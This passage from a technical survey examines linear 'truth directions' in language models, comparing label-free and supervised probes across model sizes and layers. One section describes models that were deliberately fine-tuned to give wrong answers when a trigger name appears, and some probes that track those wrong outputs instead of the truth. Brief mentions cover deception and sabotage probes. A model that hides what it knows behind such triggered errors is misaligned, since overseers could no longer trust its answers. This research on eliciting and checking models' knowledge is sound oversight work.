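Marks and Tegmark proposed, based on results like these, that models represent more abstract features as they grow. In their account, small models mostly represent surface properties of the text. Models of intermediate size may represent something like the close association between "Beijing" and "China", which correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Large models represent truth itself, or something close to it, across topics.

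The two-feature example can make this more precise. Let $u$ be the direction for truth and $v$ the direction for close association. In affirmative statements the two features agree, so true and false statements separate along $a\,u + b\,v$. In negated statements they disagree, so the separation runs along $a\,u - b\,v$. The angle $\varphi$ between these two axes satisfies

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

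The axes point in opposite directions (cosine near −1) if association dominates, are perpendicular if the two features are equally strong, and line up if truth dominates. A model can therefore move between these patterns through gradual changes in the same two features, without acquiring a new concept.

The formula also predicts a sudden change in how well supervised probes transfer to negated statements. A probe that learned the direction $a\,u + b\,v$ from affirmative statements gives negated statements a score proportional to $(a^2 - b^2)\,t$, so it misclassifies all of them until $a$ exceeds $b$, and then classifies them all correctly.

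### Transfer does not always improve

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared the published transfer results with a classifier that uses only the words and letters of a statement, without access to the model. The probes in the table are supervised mass-mean probes.

| Training data | Test data | Wording alone | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger" | "Smaller" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
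| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |

The 7% accuracy in the first row means that the probe separates true from false "smaller" statements almost perfectly but reverses the labels, as the PCA plots would suggest. On the 70-billion-parameter model the labels are no longer reversed, but accuracy is only 55%, barely above chance. A mass-mean probe trained on "larger" statements alone evidently doesn't learn the common direction in the plots.

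Transfer from cities to negated cities gets much worse in the larger model, which is a problem for the abstraction hypothesis. According to the formula, truth became more prominent than its competing feature for number comparisons but less prominent for cities. The choice of layer and token may contribute, since Marks and Tegmark found that the largest model summarises statements at the full stop only for some kinds of text.

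Training on statements together with their opposites removes most of these failures at both sizes. A classifier that sees only the wording scores at chance on the last two tests, so the probes must be using something the model computed. Accuracy within the number datasets doesn't show this, because Garg's wording classifier reached 97% to 99% there. A statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, and a classifier can learn that without comparing the numbers.

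### Changing the model's answer

A direction can separate true from false statements without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, Marks and Tegmark gave the models Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new translation to label. They then shifted the activations around the end of the new statement along a probe's direction. The shift was just large enough to move the probe's output from its average for false statements to its average for true ones, or the reverse.

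Let $PD$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. For false statements, the effect of the shift is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_{\text{shifted}} - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

where $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ are the averages for true and false statements before any shift. NIE stands for normalised indirect effect. Suppose $PD$ is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the latter to 0.2. The effect is then $0.8/1.4 = 0.57$, so the model has moved 57% of the way towards treating false statements as true. A value of 0 means no change, and values slightly above 1 mean the shift overshot.

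| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger" and "smaller" | CCS (label-free) | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Cities and negated cities | CCS (label-free) | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
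| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The CCS direction from number comparisons has almost no effect on the 13-billion-parameter model and a large effect on the 70-billion one. This looks like strong evidence that truth emerges with size, although the change isn't specific to label-free probes, since logistic regression shows nearly the same increase.

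The last row is also evidence against a sudden emergence. The smaller model already had a direction that almost completely switched its answers, and the mass-mean probe found it from city statements. In the larger model, other data or other probes were more likely to find such a direction. Truth may be more salient in the larger model, or more similar across topics, but the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

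A large effect does not prove that the direction represents truth. On the 13-billion-parameter model, a mass-mean direction from the dataset of likely and unlikely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. For Spanish translations, truth and text probability correlate at 0.95, so shifting one will tend to shift the other. These tests also cover only two model sizes.

The evidence for the abstraction hypothesis comes from one family of models and from simple statements that nobody disputes. On such statements, a probe for truth would behave like a probe for what most people believe or for what is easy to verify.

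### Evidence from other models

In an early follow-up, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined whether one direction could serve many kinds of task. A hyperplane is the flat boundary between the two sides of a linear probe. They trained supervised probes on 14 types of task and tested them on three others. Their mass-mean probe averaged 70.5% on the 7B LLaMA 2 chat model and 73.9% on the 13B one. They took this as a sign that more advanced models have a more pronounced truthfulness direction.

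This is weak support for an effect of size, since the best result, 77.1%, came from Mistral 7B, a base model with about half as many parameters as the 13B model. Larger models may also know more of the answers. When Liu and colleagues asked the LLaMA 2 models directly whether an answer was correct, accuracy rose with model size from 64.8% to 72.7%, a larger gain than the probe's.

Negation tests the geometry better because the facts stay the same. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained supervised probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They used eight Llama models and counted the topics on which a probe transferred.

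| Models | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Llama 3.1 8B does as well as Llama 2 13B and much better than Llama 2 7B, which is almost the same size as Llama 3.1 8B. So the trend follows how capable a model is, or how it was trained, more closely than its parameter count. Bao and colleagues also describe it as a trend in capability.

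A probe was considered successful if its AUROC was above 0.5, so a nearly useless probe at 0.51 would pass and one at 0.49 would fail. In the two-feature model, the count depends only on whether truth is stronger than its competitor on each topic. A modest change in their relative strength could therefore raise a model's count from zero topics to four.

The same paper also uses a more gradual measure, the variance between the true and false groups divided by the variance within them, computed at each layer. This ratio had a clear peak in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Llama 2 7B it peaked clearly only for Spanish translations. True and false statements are further apart, relative to their spread, in the newer model. However, computing the ratio requires labels, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a label-free probe would find the truth direction.

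*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compares 14 models, none with much more than 3 billion parameters. It uses pairs of affirmative statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Much like the PCA probe, its method finds the strongest direction among the pair differences, using labels only to set the direction's sign and choose the layer. The table gives AUROCs on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset of factual claims.

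| Family | Parameters | Label-free direction | Supervised probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Granite | 1 billion | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite | 3 billion | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |

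The label-free direction improves with model size in all three families. The supervised probe improves nearly as much, so the gap between them hardly changes. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from more readable information rather than from truth becoming more prominent. Larger models also have more factual knowledge. The largest Qwen 2.5 model completed 38% of CounterFact prompts correctly, compared with 28% for the smallest.

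The gap does not consistently shrink within each family as models' factual knowledge increases, although Vicidomini argues that it does. The larger Granite model has more factual knowledge than the smaller one but a slightly wider gap, and Qwen's gap widens before it narrows. With 250 pairs, changes of about a point are probably noise. Family matters more than size here, since the gap is at least 1.9 times as wide in both Llama models as in any of the three Qwen models.

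These results show that a label-free probe can improve steadily with model size while truth becomes little or no easier to find relative to the supervised ceiling. They don't rule out the larger shifts reported for LLaMA 2 between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

### Measuring how far a direction stands out

A probe's accuracy shows only whether truth was more salient than the other features the probe could have found. Schouten and Bloem proposed a better measure of salience that also shows by how much. It compares all the directions in which the members of contrast pairs differ.

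The PCA probe maximises $\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the positions of a pair's two texts along some direction, so it can pick a direction just because the activations vary a lot along it. The new method drops the first two terms and looks for directions that maximise $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$. Along these directions, the two members of each pair land far apart on opposite sides. In matrix form this is an eigenvalue problem,

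$$(D^\top D - X^\top X)\,w = \mu\,w$$

where the rows of $D$ are the pair differences, the rows of $X$ are the individual activations, and $\mu$ is the score (the eigenvalue) of direction $w$.

The change can greatly improve accuracy. On product reviews, with activations from the full stop, the PCA probe was 53% accurate and the eigenvalue method was 93% accurate. On number comparisons, they were 56% and 93% accurate. But the change would not help in the two-feature example, because the competing feature there also takes opposite values in the two texts.

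If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the contrast pairs isolate a single feature, as happened with product reviews. COPA, a dataset about the plausible causes and effects of everyday events, had two eigenvalues that stood out. The leading direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. So the model had some readable information about the right answer, but sentiment was more salient.

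CCS results were also unstable when the eigenvalues were flat or divided. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starting points on each dataset, using one layer of Llama 2 7B. The table shows accuracy at the token carrying the answer.

| Dataset | Lowest CCS run | Median CCS run | Highest CCS run | Eigenvalue method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 86% | 87% | 88% | 87% |
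| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 49% | 86% | 90% | 82% |
| Causes and effects (COPA) | 51% | 55% | 68% | 53% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 46% | 50% | 61% | 50% |

On SNLI, two runs on the same model and data can differ by 41 points. A comparison of model sizes with one run per model could show almost any trend on such a dataset.

The two-feature example suggests that the variation comes from CCS's random starting direction. If the two texts of each pair are at $+d/2$ and $-d/2$, CCS can bring its loss close to zero with a direction dominated by either feature. With small training steps and the corrected loss, it keeps whichever feature dominates the starting direction. Truth dominates it with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(a/b)$, which is 37%, 48% and 52% for the three values of $a$ in the first table. The average accuracy over many runs would be 69%, 74%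 and 76%, while the PCA probe jumps from 50% to 100% over the same range. Whether truth seems to emerge suddenly or gradually can therefore depend on the probe.

Schouten and Bloem applied their method to only one model, so the eigenvalues can't yet show a trend with size. But their results cast doubt on one of the negative findings. For city statements with and without "not", the leading direction in Llama 2 7B separated true from false statements, and the next one tracked whether the un-negated version was true. Truth was apparently the stronger feature in the same model where Bao and colleagues found no transfer to negation on any topic.

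The results may disagree because the studies probed different layers. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 or 13, while Schouten and Bloem used layer 16. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions depend strongly on the layer. A small model that seems to lack a consistent truth direction may form one in a later layer than the one probed.

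### Narrow datasets and mixed text

Salience is relative to a particular set of activations. Truth can stand out in a dataset of uniform city statements because few other features vary much. The same truth direction would be less prominent in a mixture of news, conversation and computer code, where topic, style, language and much else also vary.

Even within simple datasets, small choices determine which features stand out. Marks and Tegmark limited their comparisons to numbers between 51 and 99 because the size of the numbers dominated the top components when the range was wider. When they used the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes captured the word itself, grouping statements that ended in "China" whether or not they were true. Limiting the range and using the full stop are sensible choices for studying the geometry of truth, but they also make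 truth more salient than in ordinary text.

In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Vicidomini found that the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. In the two-feature model, this means the feature that reverses under negation has about 2.4 times the variance of the truth feature. Adding negated statements to the training data should therefore be enough to make a PCA probe pick that feature instead of truth.

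The strongest direction among the mixed pairs had a cosine of 0.959 with the direction that reverses under negation and only 0.157 with the general truth direction. Yet the general direction, which was found using labels, classified negated statements with an AUROC of 0.954.

Mixing sources had a similar effect in the same model. On CounterFact alone, the label-free direction had an AUROC of 0.792 and the supervised probe 0.854. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the supervised probe hardly changed, at 0.841, but the label-free direction fell to 0.638. Vicidomini attributes the wider gap to forcing one direction to fit different kinds of statement, which is probably part of the explanation. But a single direction scored only 0.656 on TruthfulQA alone, and without a supervised score for the same data, it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the mixing.

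Truth is especially hard for a label-free probe to find in mixed text if each task has its own truth direction. Suppose a dataset combines five tasks in equal parts, and truth has variance $a^2$ along a separate, perpendicular direction for each. Each direction then has a variance of only $a^2/5$ in the combined data. Another feature that lies along the same direction in all five tasks keeps its full variance, so the probe can find that feature instead, even if truth has the larger variance within every task.

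Researchers disagree about how much truth directions differ between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of supervised probes from different tasks have nearly perpendicular directions and transfer poorly. However, it uses a generous threshold, counting any cosine below 0.5 as nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to zero, so probes with a cosine of 0.4 would still be much more similar than two random directions.

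*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds both domain-specific and general truth directions. Some supervised probes failed outside their own domain, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. A smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern of transfer. A label-free probe can find the general direction only if that direction varies more than everything else in the mixture, because, as Canavan and colleagues found, unsupervised methods mostly follow the most salient feature.

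None of these studies measures how much of the variance truth accounts for in one fixed mixture of text, across several sizes of the same model. The LLaMA 2 results come closest, but they show truth standing out among statements chosen to differ in little besides truth.

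## Which layers carry truth, and how can one be chosen without labels?

Truth is usually easiest to read from a model's middle or later layers, but not the last one. Researchers know this mainly from testing many layers against correct answers. Someone without labels must choose a layer another way. A bad choice can mislead, because some layers give probes that copy the model's mistakes or call nearly every true statement false.

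### Late layers can follow the model's output

Burns and colleagues ran CCS and a supervised probe on every second layer of their six models. In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS worked better at the middle layers than at the last layer, which suggests that it doesn't only recover what a model is about to output.

The choice of layer mattered more with the absurd prefix in front of UnifiedQA's prompts. CCS stayed about as accurate on the encoder, but on the decoder its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The model's own zero-shot accuracy fell by a similar amount, so a probe close to the output seems to pick up the output's errors.

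The encoder and decoder probes differ in input as well as depth, though. To probe the encoder, Burns and colleagues gave it the question and the proposed answer together. To probe the decoder, they gave the question to the encoder and only the answer to the decoder.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 37 + 15 = 62. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 quirky models.

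They then trained supervised probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually still gave the correct answer even though the model now output the wrong one. In later layers, the results were less predictable, and some probes matched the model's output instead. This problem can't be detected from Alice's prompts alone, because the truth and the model's output agree on all of them.

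The hardest test applied probes trained on Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues report the share of a gap in AUROC that each probe closes. The gap runs from 0.53, for a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers and scored against the truth, to 0.87, for a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The AUROCs in the table are calculated from these shares and the two endpoints.

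| Probe | Training data | Share of gap closed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs (supervised) | Alice's easy questions | 75% | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| PCA probe | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| CCS | All questions | 15% | 0.58 |
| PCA probe | All questions | 36% | 0.65 |

The main advantage of a label-free probe is that it can train on questions nobody can answer, but in the last two rows the extra questions made it much worse. One likely reason is that Bob's wrong answers introduce a competing feature, namely whether Bob would accept an answer. This feature flips between the two texts of a pair, just as truth does, so nothing in either method favors truth over it.

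Varied wording caused a similar failure. On Mistral 7B, CCS closed 67% of the gap when every question used the same template and −1% when templates were mixed at random. The PCA probe fell from 59% to 6%, but logistic regression on the same kind of pairs fell only from 87% to 83%, so the information was still there in linear form. Finding a good layer doesn't help much if other features vary more than truth at that layer.

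CCS and PCA probes had one advantage over supervised probes. Across all models and layers, their score on Alice's easy questions was a good predictor of their score on Bob's hard ones. A supervised probe could do very well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones, especially if it came from a late layer. With the label-free methods, a layer that does badly on the hard questions also tends to get a low score on questions that people can check.

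### Inverted probes in early layers

Probing too early a layer causes a different problem, because the probe can fail on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues trained supervised probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative city statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on the negated versions, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. Probes trained the same way on the middle and later layers handled negation well.

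To explain the inversion, Poulis and colleagues used a model of truth directions by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, which also appears in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025). It describes the activation of a statement as

$$x = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is an average activation, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction, and $t_P$ is the polarity-dependent direction, which separates true from false statements in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements.

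The product $\tau p$ is +1 when the city and the country match and −1 when they don't, whether or not the statement contains "not". So $t_P$ plays the same role as close association in the two-feature model of LLaMA 2. As in that model, if $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, a probe trained only on affirmative statements is inverted on negated ones wherever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$.

The measurements fit this account. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. The general direction overtook the polarity-dependent one shortly after layer 10, the last layer where the probes were inverted.

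Poulis and colleagues conclude that probes on early layers capture surface features and that the model has not yet computed truth. The second claim seems right, but by layer 4 the model already associates Paris with France, which is the factual part of the task and more than a surface feature. The early layers do not yet account for how "not" changes a statement's truth.

In Llama 3.1 8B, truth directions change from reversed to shared over about ten layers. A similar change occurs across the LLaMA 2 models as size increases. A study that probes one layer per model could therefore mistake a difference in depth for a difference in size.

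### What cancels in a negation pair

The same equation predicts that some label-free probes should avoid the inversion. Take a contrast pair made of a statement and its negation. If the affirmative text has truth value $\tau$, the negated one has truth value $-\tau$ and $p = -1$. After CCS subtracts each group's mean, the two activations are

$$\tilde x^+ = \tau\, t_G + \tau\, t_P$$
$$\tilde x^- = -\tau\, t_G + (-\tau)(-1)\, t_P = -\tau\, t_G + \tau\, t_P$$

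and their difference is

$$\tilde x^+ - \tilde x^- = 2\tau\, t_G$$

The polarity-dependent term cancels. The PCA probe only uses these differences, so it can't pick $t_P$ however strong that direction is.

CCS scores each activation separately, but its loss has a similar effect. Suppose $t_P$ is twice as long as $t_G$, which is about the ratio at layer 7, and the two are perpendicular. Along $t_P$, both texts in a pair get the same score, say 2 for some pairs and −2 for others, which the sigmoid turns into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The average loss over the two kinds of pair is 0.97. Along $t_G$, the two texts get opposite scores, 1 and −1, so the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 and the loss is only 0.07. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has a loss of 0.25, which is still lower than the loss along $t_P$.

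CCS and PCA probes trained on negation pairs should therefore find the general truth direction even in layers 4 to 10, where supervised probes trained on affirmative statements fail. This prediction comes from a simplified model, which assumes that "not" shifts every activation by the same amount, apart from its effect on truth, and that nothing else differs between the two texts. In layers where $t_G$ is weak, a small violation of either assumption could influence the probe more than truth does.

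The prediction also depends on how the pairs are built. In a pair like "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", both texts are affirmative, so the difference is $2\tau(t_G + t_P)$ and neither term cancels. A label-free probe trained on such pairs should invert on negated statements, as a supervised one would. Adding pairs in which both texts are negated doesn't restore the cancellation, which fits Vicidomini's result for mixed pairs.

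The conflicting results for Llama 2 7B also fit the prediction. Schouten and Bloem used negation pairs and found that truth was the leading direction, while Bao and colleagues trained their probes only on affirmative statements. But the two studies also probed different layers, which could also explain the difference. Training both kinds of probe on the same statements at every layer, then scoring affirmative and negated statements separately, would be a proper test.

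Such a test must also fix the probe's sign once and keep it. Burns and colleagues choose the better sign separately for each test set, which hides inversions. An AUROC of 0.02 on negated statements becomes 0.98, and layer 5 looks as good as layer 20. Mallen and colleagues choose the sign on the training distribution and keep it for the transfer test, so an inverted probe scores below 0.5.

### Arithmetic and counting

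Statements about cities are easy for a language model, but when the model has to compute something, truth becomes readable in later layers. Poulis and colleagues compared nine tasks and found that supervised probes were almost perfect from the early to middle layers for single facts, negated facts and two facts joined by "and". For equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", truth became readable in much later layers.

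In one counting task, each statement says that exactly two cities in a list are in a given country. With two cities in the list, the probe did about as well as on simple facts, perhaps because the model only needs to check whether both cities are in that country. Accuracy dropped with three cities, and only slightly further with longer lists. With five cities, the AUROC was about 0.8, and truth emerged as late as it did for arithmetic.

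A probe trained on the two-city lists scored 0.57 on the five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. So the poor transfer isn't simply due to truth being unreadable in the longer lists. However, Poulis and colleagues did not check how well the model itself answers these questions, so part of the drop may occur because the model can't count reliably.

They also measured how much of the activations' variance at layer 25 lies along the supervised truth direction. The table compares this with the variance along the strongest direction perpendicular to the truth direction.

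| Statements | Truth direction | Strongest perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| One negated fact | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Counting in a list of five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

In the row for arithmetic with one operation, a supervised probe at this layer separates correct from incorrect equations well, yet truth accounts for only 1% of the variance and another feature accounts for 33 times as much. PCA on these activations would find the other feature. Contrast pairs would probably help, because two texts with the same sum and different answers share many of the features that vary between equations. But they would have to close a large gap in variance. The best layer for a supervised probe may not be the best for a label-free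 one, which needs truth to be prominent as well as readable.

Prompts further complicate the choice of layer. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct and ended the prompt with "Answer:", the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. Adding the question sometimes improved transfer. At layer 25, for example, a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt included it.

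When the prompt asked the question but didn't end with the word "Answer", the directions stayed close to those from the bare statements. Perhaps the word matters because it makes the model prepare its response at the token that the probe uses.

Prompts may matter more than layers. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compared 2,000 supervised deception probes and found that the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer. Detecting deception is different from detecting truth, and the percentage depends on which prompts and layers are compared. Still, a layer that works well with one prompt may not work well with another.

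### How much does picking the best layer inflate accuracy?

Many papers try every layer and report the best one. Choosing the layer and measuring accuracy on the same test questions inevitably inflates the reported accuracy somewhat, and this inflation is easy to estimate for a probe that performs at chance.

Random guessing on 400 balanced test questions averages about 52% accuracy with one layer if we keep whichever of the probe's two signs scores higher. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25/400} = 2.5$ points, and keeping the better sign raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 2 points.

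With 32 independent layers, the largest excess averages about 2.35 standard deviations. The reported accuracy then averages about 56%, although no probe has learned anything. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of layers and questions.

| Layers tried | 200 questions | 400 questions | 4,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.8% | 52.0% | 50.6% |
| 12 | 56.9% | 54.9% | 51.5% |
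| 32 | 58.3% | 55.9% | 51.9% |
| 80 | 59.4% | 56.7% | 52.1% |

Burns and colleagues had 400 test questions for most datasets and 200 for COPA. Their main results use the last layer, so only the choice of sign inflates them.

Real layers are not independent. Each one adds to the activations of the layer before, so probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes. If all 32 layers gave identical answers, the average would stay at 52% however many were tried. For real models, it should lie between 52% and 56%.

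*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this inflation in supervised probes for a different feature, the characters in a word. For each part of the data, it compared the accuracy at the best layer with the accuracy at a layer chosen on the other parts. The average difference was between 0.1 and 1.9 points, depending on the task. The difference would be larger for a label-free probe whose sign is also chosen for the best accuracy.

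This matters when comparing model sizes because larger models usually have more layers, and so more chances at a high score. With 400 questions, though, going from 32 to 80 independent layers adds only 0.8 points. The effect is also easy to avoid by probing the same number of layers in every model, as *Character Information in Language Models* did with 12.

Choosing the layer on separate questions removes the inflation from the accuracy estimate, but someone without labels could not choose the layer this way.

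### Does the best depth move with size?

If the best layer always sat at the same relative depth, we could use labelled experiments on small or old models to choose where to probe a new one. The best evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), which tested supervised probes on every layer of seven Qwen 2.5 base models. The data were pairs of short factual statements that differ only in the answer, with 100,000 labels for training. The last column shows how much higher the error (1 − AUROC) was at the last layer than at the best one.

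| Parameters | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Extra error at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24 | 16 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 18 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3 billion | 36 | 27 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 19 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 31 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 45 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72 billion | 80 | 64 | 80% | 0.018 |

Across the seven models, the best layer number rises from 16 to 64, but its relative depth stays between 64% and 80%. Relative depth is greatest in the largest model and second greatest in the 3-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation between size and relative depth is 0.57, and seven models in random order would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in five. The best layer may therefore shift slightly later as models grow, but these results can't establish that.

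Using the last layer instead of the best one seems to increase the error by roughly a third in both the smallest and the largest model. The extra error falls from 0.084 to 0.018 as models grow, but the best layer's error also falls, from about 0.26 to about 0.06, judging by results for the same type of probe with a million labels.

The best layer depends more on how researchers define "best" than on model size. Marks and Tegmark looked for layers that affected the model's answer and chose layer 15 of 40 (38% depth) in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Wu and Wei looked for the layer with the highest score on new statements from the training dataset. All their statements were affirmative, and nothing encouraged the models to give wrong answers. A layer at 75% depth could therefore score highest in their test and still follow the model's output, rather than the truth, on prompts like Bob's.

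### Choosing a layer without labels

The usual rules for choosing a layer all need labels. Marks and Tegmark had to know which statements were true to swap activations between true and false ones. Bao and colleagues chose layers by the ratio of the variance between true and false statements to the variance within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks, so a layer chosen with labels from one task may be wrong for another.

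Mallen and colleagues proposed a rule designed to avoid late layers that follow the output. Let $A_\ell$ be the AUROC of the probe at layer $\ell$ on held-out questions like those in its training data, and let $A_{\max}$ be the highest value at any layer. They choose the earliest layer for which

$$A_\ell - 0.5 \ge 0.95\,(A_{\max} - 0.5)$$

If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule selects the first layer that scores at least 0.88. The rule requires labels only for easy questions, and people can often provide those labels.

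However, the rule would fail badly on the affirmative city statements that Poulis and colleagues used. Probes were nearly perfect on those statements from layer 4, so the rule would choose a layer around that point, where the probe is inverted on negated statements. The earliest layer is a safe choice only if the labelled questions include negation, or whatever else might reverse the probe.

The simplest way to choose a layer without labels is to use a fixed relative depth. For factual statements, the Qwen results suggest about 70%, which is layer 22 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, well past the inverted layers. This method still depends on labels indirectly, because the depth comes from labeled experiments on earlier models. It also assumes that the new model and questions resemble the earlier ones, and the arithmetic results show that they may not.

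Another option is to train CCS at every layer and keep the one with the lowest loss. Burns and colleagues did something similar to choose between the encoder and decoder. For UnifiedQA, CCS was more accurate on the half they chose, by 1.1 points with ordinary prompts and 10.3 points with the absurd prefix. This is encouraging, but they were choosing between only two sets of activations, while choosing a layer can mean comparing dozens.

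The loss is only informative if the probe can't bring it close to zero at every layer, as it can when there are few pairs and the activations have many dimensions. Burns and colleagues trained on about 5,400 pairs for most datasets (600 questions, each in about nine wordings), so a low loss was informative. With fewer pairs, researchers could compute the loss on held-out pairs instead.

Even on held-out pairs, features other than truth can have a loss of zero. On Bob's prompts, CCS could get a very low loss in a late layer by predicting what Bob will say. The layer with the lowest loss is the one where *some* feature flips most cleanly between the two texts, so choosing a layer this way is more trustworthy when the pairs rule out the obvious alternatives to truth. Negation pairs rule out the polarity-dependent direction.

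Since CCS runs can differ so much on some datasets, it also seems worth checking whether runs from different starting points agree. This check doesn't require labels. Layers where the runs disagree are probably poor choices. Agreement is weaker evidence that a layer is a good choice, because all the runs may have found the same wrong feature.

### Using several layers at once

Combining layers avoids having to choose one. To detect sabotage and deception, *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains a supervised linear probe at each of six relative depths, from 30% to 90%, and combines the probes. It divides each layer's activations by their typical size so that layers with larger activations don't dominate training.

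A probe can also use all the layers together. Wu and Wei compared their one-layer probe with one that uses every layer and every token. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights and the one-layer probe has 3,584. With 32 labels, the all-layer probe did worse at every model size, by up to 0.28 in AUROC. With a million labels, it did better by 0.08 on the smallest model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest. Part of the gain may come from the extra tokens. In large models, one well-chosen layer appears to hold nearly as much information about truth as all the layers together, at least for simple facts.

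Joining all the layers into one long vector is less promising for CCS because it multiplies the number of dimensions, and with them the wrong solutions that have a near-perfect loss. Training a separate CCS probe at each layer and averaging the outputs avoids this problem. Averaging the directions would not work, because truth directions rotate between layers, as Poulis and colleagues found. For simple facts, the directions differ widely across early layers and become more alike in late layers. They converge less for arithmetic and counting.

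Averaging the layers' outputs would first require aligning their signs, because each layer's CCS probe may give high scores to either true or false answers. This can be done without labels by comparing each probe with one reference layer's probe on the same questions and reversing it if the two disagree more often than they agree. The sign of the whole group would then still have to be determined. The method would fail if the probes tracked different features, as those from early and late layers might on Bob's prompts.

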